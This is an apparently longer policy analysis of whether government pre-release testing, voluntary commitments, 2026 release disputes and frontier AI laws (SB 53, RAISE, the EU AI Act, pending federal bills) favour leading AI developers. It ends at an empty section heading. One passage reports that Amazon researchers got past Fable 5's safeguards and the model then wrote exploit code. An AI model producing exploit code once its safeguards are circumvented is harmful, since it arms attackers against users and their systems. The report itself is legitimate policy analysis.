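Voluntary commitments would be a barrier to entry only if keeping them took money or effort. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far 16 companies had kept the eight commitments that seven of them first made in 2023. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company tests its models internally or offers rewards to outsiders who find faults. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

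The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights (trained parameters) from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this measure, including Meta, Nvidia, Apple and IBM.

Since the commitments carry no penalty, a company could evidently sign, do little that the public could see, and still stay on the White House's list. Commitments this easy to neglect are unlikely to have kept a competitor out of the market. They also can't have burdened the leaders much, which weakens the argument that closeness to government mainly costs them money.

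The scores measure disclosure, though, and a company may do more than it publishes. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and companies have obvious reasons not to describe in detail how they protect their models from theft. Some signatories hardly develop models, so promises to protect models made little sense for them. Apple signed only in July 2024, five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

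The top scores are harder to reconcile with the view that the pledges were harmless. The six highest all belonged to members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry group, and early signatories generally did better than late ones. These companies may simply have tried harder, or the White House may have asked for things they were already doing. The latter would be agenda-setting of the kind Wei's interviewees described.

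The scores roughly indicate how much work each company would have left if a government made the same promises compulsory. OpenAI would have about five of the 30 items left to document, and Apple about 26. Apple can afford to catch up, so its low score evidently reflects its priorities more than its means. A small developer with Apple's score would need to hire people for much of that work, while the leaders would have finished most of theirs before the law passed.

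## The release disputes of 2026: did access help the companies that had it?

If early access protects a developer, that protection should be visible in the release disputes of 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, although the company had been testing models with the US government for nearly two years. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to. In September the White House asked both companies to keep new models from Britain's testers until American agencies had seen them.

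Like medical case reports, the 2026 release disputes each show what happened to one company, with no similar company for comparison. They can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that a testing agreement guarantees a smooth launch, but they can't show how much an agreement helps.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch.

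The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got past some of Fable's safeguards. Fable then identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Kahn (2026) reported in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the White House about it himself. Kahn doubted theories that Amazon had commercial motives, since it had $13 billion at stake in Anthropic.

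Officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Then, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

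The directive's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department's published opinions had also held that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

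Anthropic argued that the bypass revealed nothing special, because every other model it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and several weaker models of its own, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Kahn reported that many security experts also saw no offensive ability that rival models lacked.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Semafor, 2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after it went offline. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce".

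Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company did to redeploy the model. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, with its own technical staff working beside the evaluators. It also promised dedicated research teams and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing. The dispute therefore ended with Anthropic and the government working together more closely than before.

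Anthropic's testing agreement was in force throughout, and a spokesperson had told Axios in May that it had recently been updated. The agreement did not protect Anthropic from the order, which came from the same department that runs CAISI, but it may have shortened the shutdown. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Testers who had never worked with the company might have needed longer to reach a view.

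OpenAI fared much better during those weeks. On 22 June it released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. The release met little political resistance, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Both companies had testing agreements and both gave their cyber models only to selected partners, so neither the agreements nor the limited release explains why OpenAI fared better.

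Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not explained why it singled out Anthropic. Politics might explain it. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over contract terms, and Axios mentioned reports of personality clashes with the administration. Good access to the testers evidently does not guarantee a developer good relations with the officials above them.

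### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. On 24 June Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science policy, then asked OpenAI to start with a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

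OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and said such a process should not become the long-term default. The Information reported that Altman had told staff this was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible.

CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source said that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A White House official disputed the whole description and told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

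OpenAI's delay was milder than Anthropic's because OpenAI's customers lost nothing they were already using. OpenAI had also been working with the administration on this release since before the Fable shutdown. This is the best evidence from any of the disputes that contact with officials helps.

But Anthropic had also shown its model to the government before launch, so contact with officials can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI complied when officials asked it to hold back, and Anthropic reportedly did not. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that OpenAI had also just seen the consequences of refusing. Going second may have helped OpenAI more than its contacts in Washington did.

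A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that it treated all "models of that caliber" this way. If so, a developer without an agreement would have faced the same request, and would also have had to find the right officials and persuade them to start testing, while OpenAI's experts were already in the building. This is a guess, because no such developer came forward with a comparable model.

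### Britain's testers have to wait

The British dispute began when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the *Financial Times* reported that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get the model. OpenAI, by contrast, had let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

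Anthropic gave no public reason. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that British officials feared only Washington would end up reviewing frontier models. That fear looked justified on 25 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American agencies to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI tested them, "because they're American companies". The White House's stated aim was to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

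The *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the request by 11 October, and American developers could again share unreleased models with Britain, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

UK AISI lost more from this than any company did. Developers with British agreements temporarily lost a second group of experts who could find their mistakes, one with more capacity overall than its American counterpart, according to Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Developers without a British agreement lost nothing. The missing test did not delay Mythos 5.1, which suggests that British testing is not much of a barrier to release for American companies.

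The episode shows that a standing agreement secures little when a more powerful government objects. Britain had already run into this in June, when it asked for an exemption from the controls on Fable and Mythos. A source close to Trump said there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. If Washington permanently insisted on going first, a newcomer could not use good relations with London to avoid the American queue.

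### Did competitors gain?

The June and July restrictions overlapped, so Anthropic and OpenAI took turns at having the better position:

| Period in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 June (14 days) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline | GPT-5.5 on sale, cyber version updated |
| 26 June–1 July (5 days) | Fable 5 offline, Mythos 5 returning to selected US institutions | GPT-5.6 limited to approved partners |
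| 1–9 July (8 days) | Fable 5 back on sale | GPT-5.6 still limited |

OpenAI therefore had two weeks without competition from Anthropic's best public model, and Anthropic had about one week without competition from OpenAI's. Neither company published sales figures that would show whether customers switched. Both kept selling their older models, and a business that has built its software around one supplier rarely switches within two weeks.

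If customers did move, they could most easily go to another leading developer, which would leave the leaders as a group about as strong as before. The shutdown could still help newcomers over a longer period. De Mooy observed in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) that Anthropic's customers discovered without warning that the government could switch off a critical supplier. Some of them may now want a second supplier, or an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

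Chinese open-weight developers welcomed the June controls, according to Kahn. In July one of them, Moonshot AI, launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks called it "concerning" and warned that the rest of the world would not follow America's rules, The Next Web reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Moonshot must have started training K3 well before the controls, so they could have affected only how many customers were willing to try the model, not how good it was.

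All this evidence comes from two companies with testing agreements, and there was no similar developer without one to compare them with. Officials sought agreements with these companies because their models were so capable, and restricted the models for the same reason. This is the selection effect again, so the fact that the government restricted two of the five companies with agreements and no company without one doesn't show that agreements are harmful.

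Both American restrictions also came before the White House finished its review framework on 1 August. Officials were improvising, so their decisions may be a poor guide to how they will treat the next developer. And delays of two or three weeks are very weak evidence about market positions that companies build over years.

### Licensing or pressure?

Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the events of that summer amount to a licensing system. No single step created it, he says, but the administration now decides which standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. He sees the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later developer, which makes the scheme voluntary in name only. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries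 that a president could use the same power to hold back one company's model while a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested, released its own.

Dean Ball, a libertarian who briefly helped to shape the Trump administration's AI policy and now criticises it, reached a similar view. Kahn quotes him as saying that "AI is licensed now", but under secret requirements that change constantly and that officials enforce more harshly against organisations they dislike. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the result a "backdoor licensing regime".

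The administration responds that the June executive order rules out mandatory licensing and that companies decide for themselves when to release. Some critics also doubt that there was anything as orderly as a licensing system. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the policy as volatile. Just Security expected more one-off private directives unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules. On this reading, officials put pressure on individual companies as concerns arose.

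Informal pressure can still work. Industry representatives were reluctant to press the White House for answers for fear of provoking export controls, according to a Politico report summarised by PYMNTS. Anthropic, the one developer reported to have refused a request to pause, lost both its new models within days. In practice, then, developers needed the government's consent that June for the most powerful cyber models.

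But a licence is valuable to an incumbent airline or bank because it gives a legal right to operate that unlicensed competitors lack. OpenAI got no such right when officials stopped objecting to GPT-5.6, and Lutnick could have sent it a letter like Anthropic's the following week. The companies were allowed to release their models, but they got no lasting entitlement like the quotas Stigler described. They have more reason to stay on good terms with officials than to defend the arrangement, and both OpenAI and Anthropic asked for it to change.

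### How licensing could protect a company it hurts

Anthropic's June statement said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Critics found it ironic that a company that had called for regulation was complaining about being regulated. Anthropic lost 19 days to a bad process, but a well-designed one might not hurt it, or might hurt its rivals more.

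Anthropic's other models stayed on sale throughout the shutdown. If a tenth of a leader's revenue depends on its newest model, as in the earlier worked example, losing that model for 19 days costs it about 0.5% of a year's revenue. A start-up with only one model would lose 5.2%, and might also lose customers who had only recently signed up. A licensing system that imposed such delays on all developers would hurt both companies and widen the gap between them.

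A small company would struggle to match the effort that ended these disputes. Anthropic sent a delegation of senior executives to Washington and held daily talks. In the month before the launch, it had already doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards by moving them from other teams, and it then offered staff and computing power to the government. If officials came to expect such offers, making them would in effect become a requirement for entering the market. Anthropic also said it would contribute tests and tools for a common industry standard, so its methods could shape the requirements its competitors have to meet.

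Investors could strengthen the effect. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Kahn thought the controls might be good news for investors in start-ups that make narrow tools for particular professions, because export rules are less likely to cover such tools. Such investment helps some small companies but draws money away from anyone trying to build a rival frontier model.

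Nolan reported that open-source developers feared buyers would prefer "government-approved" closed models, and that they weren't sure whether they could submit their own. Kahn thought Amazon, Microsoft and Google could become the only approved gatekeepers because they are best placed to check who their customers are, though he rejected the theory that they had conspired to bring this about.

This protection fails if customers can easily get a good model that needs no licence. Officials had left open-weight models out of the review for the time being, and Kimi K3 was available to anyone. The review may also burden the leaders but not their followers. Nolan noted reports that submitted models would stay in high-security environments where the company's employees had limited access. A developer that uses its newest model to help build the next one could lose up to a month of that help. Licensing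 would protect incumbents best if it covered every capable model, so the open-weight exemption matters more to this argument than the strictness of any test.

### The customers who get models first

Early access also gives some customers an advantage. Trusted partners can use a model before everyone else, so a bank can check its systems with the best available model before attackers get anything similar. A cybersecurity company can use it to find flaws that its competitors will miss.

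At first the developers chose these customers themselves, Anthropic through Glasswing and OpenAI through a programme called Daybreak. Roytburg and Nolan describe how, for GPT-5.6, OpenAI shared customers' names with the government and officials gave feedback. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* describes OpenAI as unhappy with this approval process but convinced that it was temporary. According to The Next Web, however, CNBC's sources said in July that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists would now need explicit government approval. The White House denied that it approves releases and called participation voluntary.

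The number of partners varied with the model. Around 20 organisations got GPT-5.6 at first, while more than 100 were on the list attached to Lutnick's letter about Mythos 5. TokenFeed, a minor site whose account needs better confirmation, reported that the White House at one point declined to let Anthropic add about 70 companies to the roughly 50 that already had Mythos. According to TokenFeed, one reason was the government's worry that more users would leave less of the model's capacity for officials.

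No one has published the criteria for approving users. Lutnick wrote only that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain partners. Anthropic described the first approved users of Mythos 5 as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Semafor reported that officials were concerned that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecoms company. Nationality and infrastructure seem to have counted, but a hospital or a small security company could not tell from these statements whether it would qualify. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* also found the criteria for OpenAI's customers unclear.

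De Mooy calls the selection of partners an "industrial policy without accountability" and thinks it may be the most consequential part of the process. She expects that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place. Her argument about fairness between customers is strong, but she gives no example of a company that lost business because a competitor was on the list. Because the lists are secret, such a company might not know why it had lost.

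The partner lists have mixed effects for developers. Early users may build a model into their systems and keep using it, which favours its supplier. But a list of 20 also limits sales. Glasswing's membership raises a more specific problem because it includes Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell AI models or access to them. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures with these companies. It has invited other developers to join, but those without early access to the models would have less experience to draw on.

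De Mooy points out that the American government published the key lengths that triggered export controls on encryption but kept its methods of assessment classified. She proposes the same division for AI, with public thresholds and eligibility criteria, a written reason for each restriction, and release by default when the review period ends. A start-up could then tell before training a model whether the model would face a review, and a hospital could apply for early access without already being a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI.

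## Legal texts: who is covered, who is exempt and who gets help

California already has the kind of public threshold that De Mooy proposes for Washington. Under SB 53, a company can tell from its use of computing power and its accounts whether the law covers it. Each year a state department must consider whether to update the definitions, partly so that developers can determine before they start training whether they will be covered. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), also states the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

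Legislators elsewhere say much the same, but they measure size differently, and the choice of measure decides which newcomers they spare.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Heaviest duties fall on | Who is spared or helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Smaller frontier developers, which have fewer duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Smaller frontier developers, which have fewer duties |
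| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Makers of models above 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue | Companies that sign the code of practice |
| EU AI sandboxes | National deadline postponed to August 2027 | National authorities, which have to run them | Small firms, which get free entry and priority |
| SANDBOX Act (US) | Bill introduced in September 2025 | Federal agencies, which would handle applications | Companies that win waivers from federal rules |
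| FRONTIER Act (US) | Bill introduced in July 2026, since revised | About five companies, in the July version | Companies below the computing threshold |
| MONITOR Act (US) | Bill introduced on 3 December 2026 | Developers releasing advanced models | Independent verifiers, which would do the testing |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | Third parties harmed by a model's unintended actions |

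### What the thresholds measure

California counts a model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) to train it, including later fine-tuning. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training to that level would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million.

A developer above that line is "large" if it and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers are exempt from these duties, but they must still report critical safety incidents within 15 days and, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier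 Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains, publish a basic transparency report for each model.

The legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 turned their own practice into law. A company could use such a law to raise its rivals' costs, but SB 53's requirement applies mainly to the leaders themselves, which makes it a poor way to hurt a small competitor.

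The RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced this test with California's revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports. The switch to revenue helped well-funded newcomers with few customers, while the lower penalty helped the leaders, which have the most duties to violate. The burden could still shift, because the state's financial regulator has broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements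 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, measured spending as well as revenue. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, describes three tiers:

- Any developer above 10²⁶ operations would owe transparency and incident reports.
- A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months would also need a published safety framework, a yearly independent audit and an entry in a public register.
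- A developer with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment. Roughly five companies are that big.

An earlier federal draft relied on revenue alone. A company needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A well-funded lab with no sales could therefore have trained frontier models without any obligations to the government. The Canary commentary calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence had been valued at $32 billion.

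A hypothetical challenger's duties depend heavily on which measure each law uses. The company earns $100 million a year, has spent $2 billion on AI in three years, mostly on computing, and has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. California gives it only the lighter duties, and New York will too, although New York's original law would have treated it as a large developer. The July FRONTIER Act would put it in the middle tier, which requires a yearly audit. In the EU, it has the same basic duties as Google.

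Measuring developers by revenue favors newcomers most, because revenue stays low until the product sells. Spending better indicates how close a company is to the frontier, and so how dangerous its models might be. A minor flaw is that the July bill's definition of spending, in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), includes money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer that tests its models more thoroughly reaches the heavier tiers slightly sooner.

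### Burdening the leaders, and two objections

Representative Scott Franklin, one of the July bill's sponsors, said it would let smaller innovators build new technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Simple arithmetic supports him. If full compliance cost every company $5 million a year, it would take 5% of revenue from a company earning $100 million but 0.025% from one earning $20 billion. An exemption for companies earning less than $500 million would spare the smaller company this cost, while the larger one would still pay it.

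However, the rule costs the leaders only 0.025% of revenue, which hardly slows them down. The exemption mainly keeps the rule from putting small companies at a disadvantage. A size threshold seriously burdens the leaders only if it comes with a more demanding requirement, such as a month's delay before each release.

One objection is that a growing company takes on the whole cost at once. In the example, a company whose revenue passes $500 million owes $5 million a year, or 1% of its revenue. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $25 million in revenue to cover that, so it might prefer to stay just below the threshold. This would matter in a slow-growing industry, but an AI company whose revenue grows fivefold in a year gets from $500 million to $525 million in about 11 days. California's threshold is also based on revenue in the previous calendar year, which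 gives the company some warning. If it first earns more than $500 million in 2027, the full duties start in January 2028.

The sudden burden is much more serious if the company crosses into a licensing system, because its only new model might then have to wait for approval. Tiers help by making each increase in burden smaller, but they don't help with a delay that starts at a single threshold.

The other objection is that customers can demand what the law does not. A hospital choosing between two models may ask both suppliers for a safety framework and an outside assessment, and it has no reason to care that the law requires these from only one of them. An exempt developer could therefore do most of the compliance work anyway to win contracts. Websites behaved somewhat like this after the GDPR, when they dropped small suppliers more often than large ones.

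Publication reduces that cost because a start-up can read the large developers' frameworks on their websites and copy what makes sense. The EU's AI Act is less helpful because, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, similar disclosures under it go to regulators.

Exemptions also reduce safety, because a small company can build a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need another law. The Canary commentary found a related gap in the July FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Secretary could suspend any frontier developer's model in an emergency, but only the verifiers of the top five or so companies would have to alert the government to such an emergency.

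As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold also begins to cover companies further from the frontier. If the price halves, the 10²⁶-operation training run in the earlier example costs $69 million instead of $139 million. California's first review of its definitions is due by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that will shape the state's approach for years. The reviewers must take account of industry's views, so the leading developers will have a chance to ask for a lower revenue threshold that would bring in close competitors.

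### What signing the European code earns

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, whatever the developer's revenue. That much computing costs about $14 million on the same assumptions about chips. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk.

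Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum is €15 million, or 15% of turnover.

Signing the code of practice gives a company three advantages. The company can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that hasn't signed must persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate. The Commission has said its AI Office will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that other companies may receive more requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments made under the code into account when it sets a fine.

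These privileges are real, and the drafters of the document that grants them held separate workshops for model providers. But any provider can get the privileges by signing it. The first signatories included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as well as Mistral and the small French developer Pleias. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A newcomer doesn't need to know anyone at the AI Office to sign, but it does need enough staff to meet the commitments.

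The Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether it treats signatories more leniently. At least one very large company, Meta, is not a signatory. If signatories do get more lenient treatment, comparing Meta with its competitors would be more informative than most comparisons in this field.

### Sandboxes for small firms

The AI Act also requires each member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, either alone or with other states. In a sandbox, a company can develop and test a system under supervision before selling it. Small firms based in the EU have priority and normally enter for free. Authorities are supposed to decide on applications within three months. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines, but it remains liable for any harm it causes.

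The sandboxes were due by August 2026, but the EU institutions agreed in May to give national authorities another year. A start-up in a country that sets up its sandbox late may therefore have to comply with the Act before it can get the promised help.

Even when they open, the sandboxes will mostly suit companies that apply AI in fields such as hiring or medicine, where the Act requires checks before sale. These companies are often customers of the leading developers. The sandboxes could make them more attractive to investors, as happened with the British fintechs, without increasing competition at the frontier.

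Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act has the same limitation. It would let companies apply through the White House science office for waivers from federal rules, for two years at a time, up to ten years in total. No federal rule requires a licence for a frontier model, so a new frontier developer would gain little from a waiver, while a company selling AI to banks or clinics could gain a lot. Ten years is much longer than the FCA's six-month tests, and a waiver that long would give the first company a lasting advantage unless its competitors could quickly get the same one.

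### Three bills that would make testing compulsory

The pending federal bills could change early access more than any of these measures. On 4 December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

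Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Critics have warned about this kind of formal licence since 2023, and it could give approved companies a legal right to sell, which informal clearance doesn't. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, a newcomer might well prefer a licensing statute with published criteria to the current secret criteria and private phone calls.

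MONITOR and FRONTIER would both leave the testing to independent verification organisations. Private verifiers could hire more staff as demand grows, which a small government office can't easily do, so queues might be shorter. But developers would probably have to pay the verifiers, adding to the fixed costs that burden small companies. A verifier that depends on a few large clients may also be reluctant to fail them. The July FRONTIER Act tried to address this by requiring a yearly report on whether the auditors remained independent of the industry.

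The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). This is in one sense the most intense form of early access, but it would be a legal duty for every covered developer rather than a standing arrangement with a chosen few, so much of the privilege would disappear. The rest would depend on staffing. If the government could afford to place evaluators only with the largest companies, the testers would again know those companies best.

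None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of FRONTIER would have replaced parts of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Complying with several laws at once is harder for a small company than for one with a large legal department. This is less of a problem for now because New York has copied California's thresholds, and SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents.

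Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and no Republican is formally backing either of the other bills, so the voluntary system may last a while.

Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it could forestall stricter rules. A company trying to burden its rivals would ask for tough requirements, so the draft supports the theory of Maxwell and colleagues more than it supports David Sacks's accusation.

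### Features that would keep testing open

Criteria are published mainly where the government does no testing of its own. The thresholds in SB 53 are public, but under that law developers assess their own models. Officials do the testing in the federal review, and its framework and benchmarks are secret.

Fixed review times are partly in place, because Executive Order 14409 limits the government's access to 30 days. In a June 2026 policy blueprint, OpenAI proposed a firmer version that would require the federal testing centre to evaluate each frontier model before release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the centre couldn't block a model, so the requirement would have force only if the centre had enough staff to keep up. The deadline would still help a newcomer by preventing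 it from losing a year in a queue, although the newcomer might reach the market without the test results that its larger competitors can show to customers.

Developers mostly lack a right to apply. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies for the federal review, but it can't go to court if officials ignore the request. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of how the government could restrict dangerous models, advises regulators to spell out what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. The credit rating reform of 2006 did roughly this for rating agencies. Mark and Scher also warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, and a right to a decision does little for a developer if its model is out of date by the time the decision comes.

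Proposed federal funding for testing has shrunk. A June 2026 draft would have given the federal centre $300 million over three years, Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reported. That is ten times its present annual budget. The July FRONTIER Act gave nearly all the work to a new office and authorised no comparable funding, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. If the state doesn't pay for tests, either the developers pay or the testers examine fewer models. California has instead created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, which would help with the cost of computing, a larger expense than testing.

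In 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, as open source. Anyone can download it for free, along with a large set of ready-made tests. A start-up could use it to answer a customer's questions or prepare for a government review. It saves months of programming, but a company still needs computing time and people who understand dangerous capabilities. Users don't have to register, so it's impossible to tell from the download figures how many are small developers. The clearest sign that small companies use any of these open routes is the European code's list of signatories, which includes several companies far from the frontier.

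### Reasons to keep the door narrow

A testing office that accepts every applicant may not test any model properly. Suppose it has 20 testers who work in teams of four and spend 30 days on each model. They can finish about 60 reviews a year. If companies submit 120 models in the first year, a company that applies at the end of that year waits roughly another year. The leading developers' models are the most likely to be dangerous, and reviews of harmless models would delay theirs.

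This is a good argument for choosing models by capability, but not by the company's existing relationship with officials. A small staff could keep the process open if every applicant first ran a public set of tests, perhaps with Inspect, and the government examined in depth only the models that scored above a published level. Some developers might deliberately make a model look weaker, so the testers would need to check a sample of the low scorers.

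Security is a harder problem, because if any company can apply and learn how officials measure a model's hacking ability, so can a front company for a hostile state. Checking applicants' owners and staff takes time and favours companies that officials already know. Some tests may have to remain available only to people with clearances, even if that reduces competition.

This kind of secrecy can still have rules. Under SB 53, a developer may remove passages from its published documents to protect trade secrets or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. From 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary of safety incidents without naming the companies. A federal testing office could report its methods and results in the same way. Developers without an agreement could then learn what kinds of failure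 the testers keep finding without seeing the tests themselves.

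## Market data: has the frontier become harder to enter?

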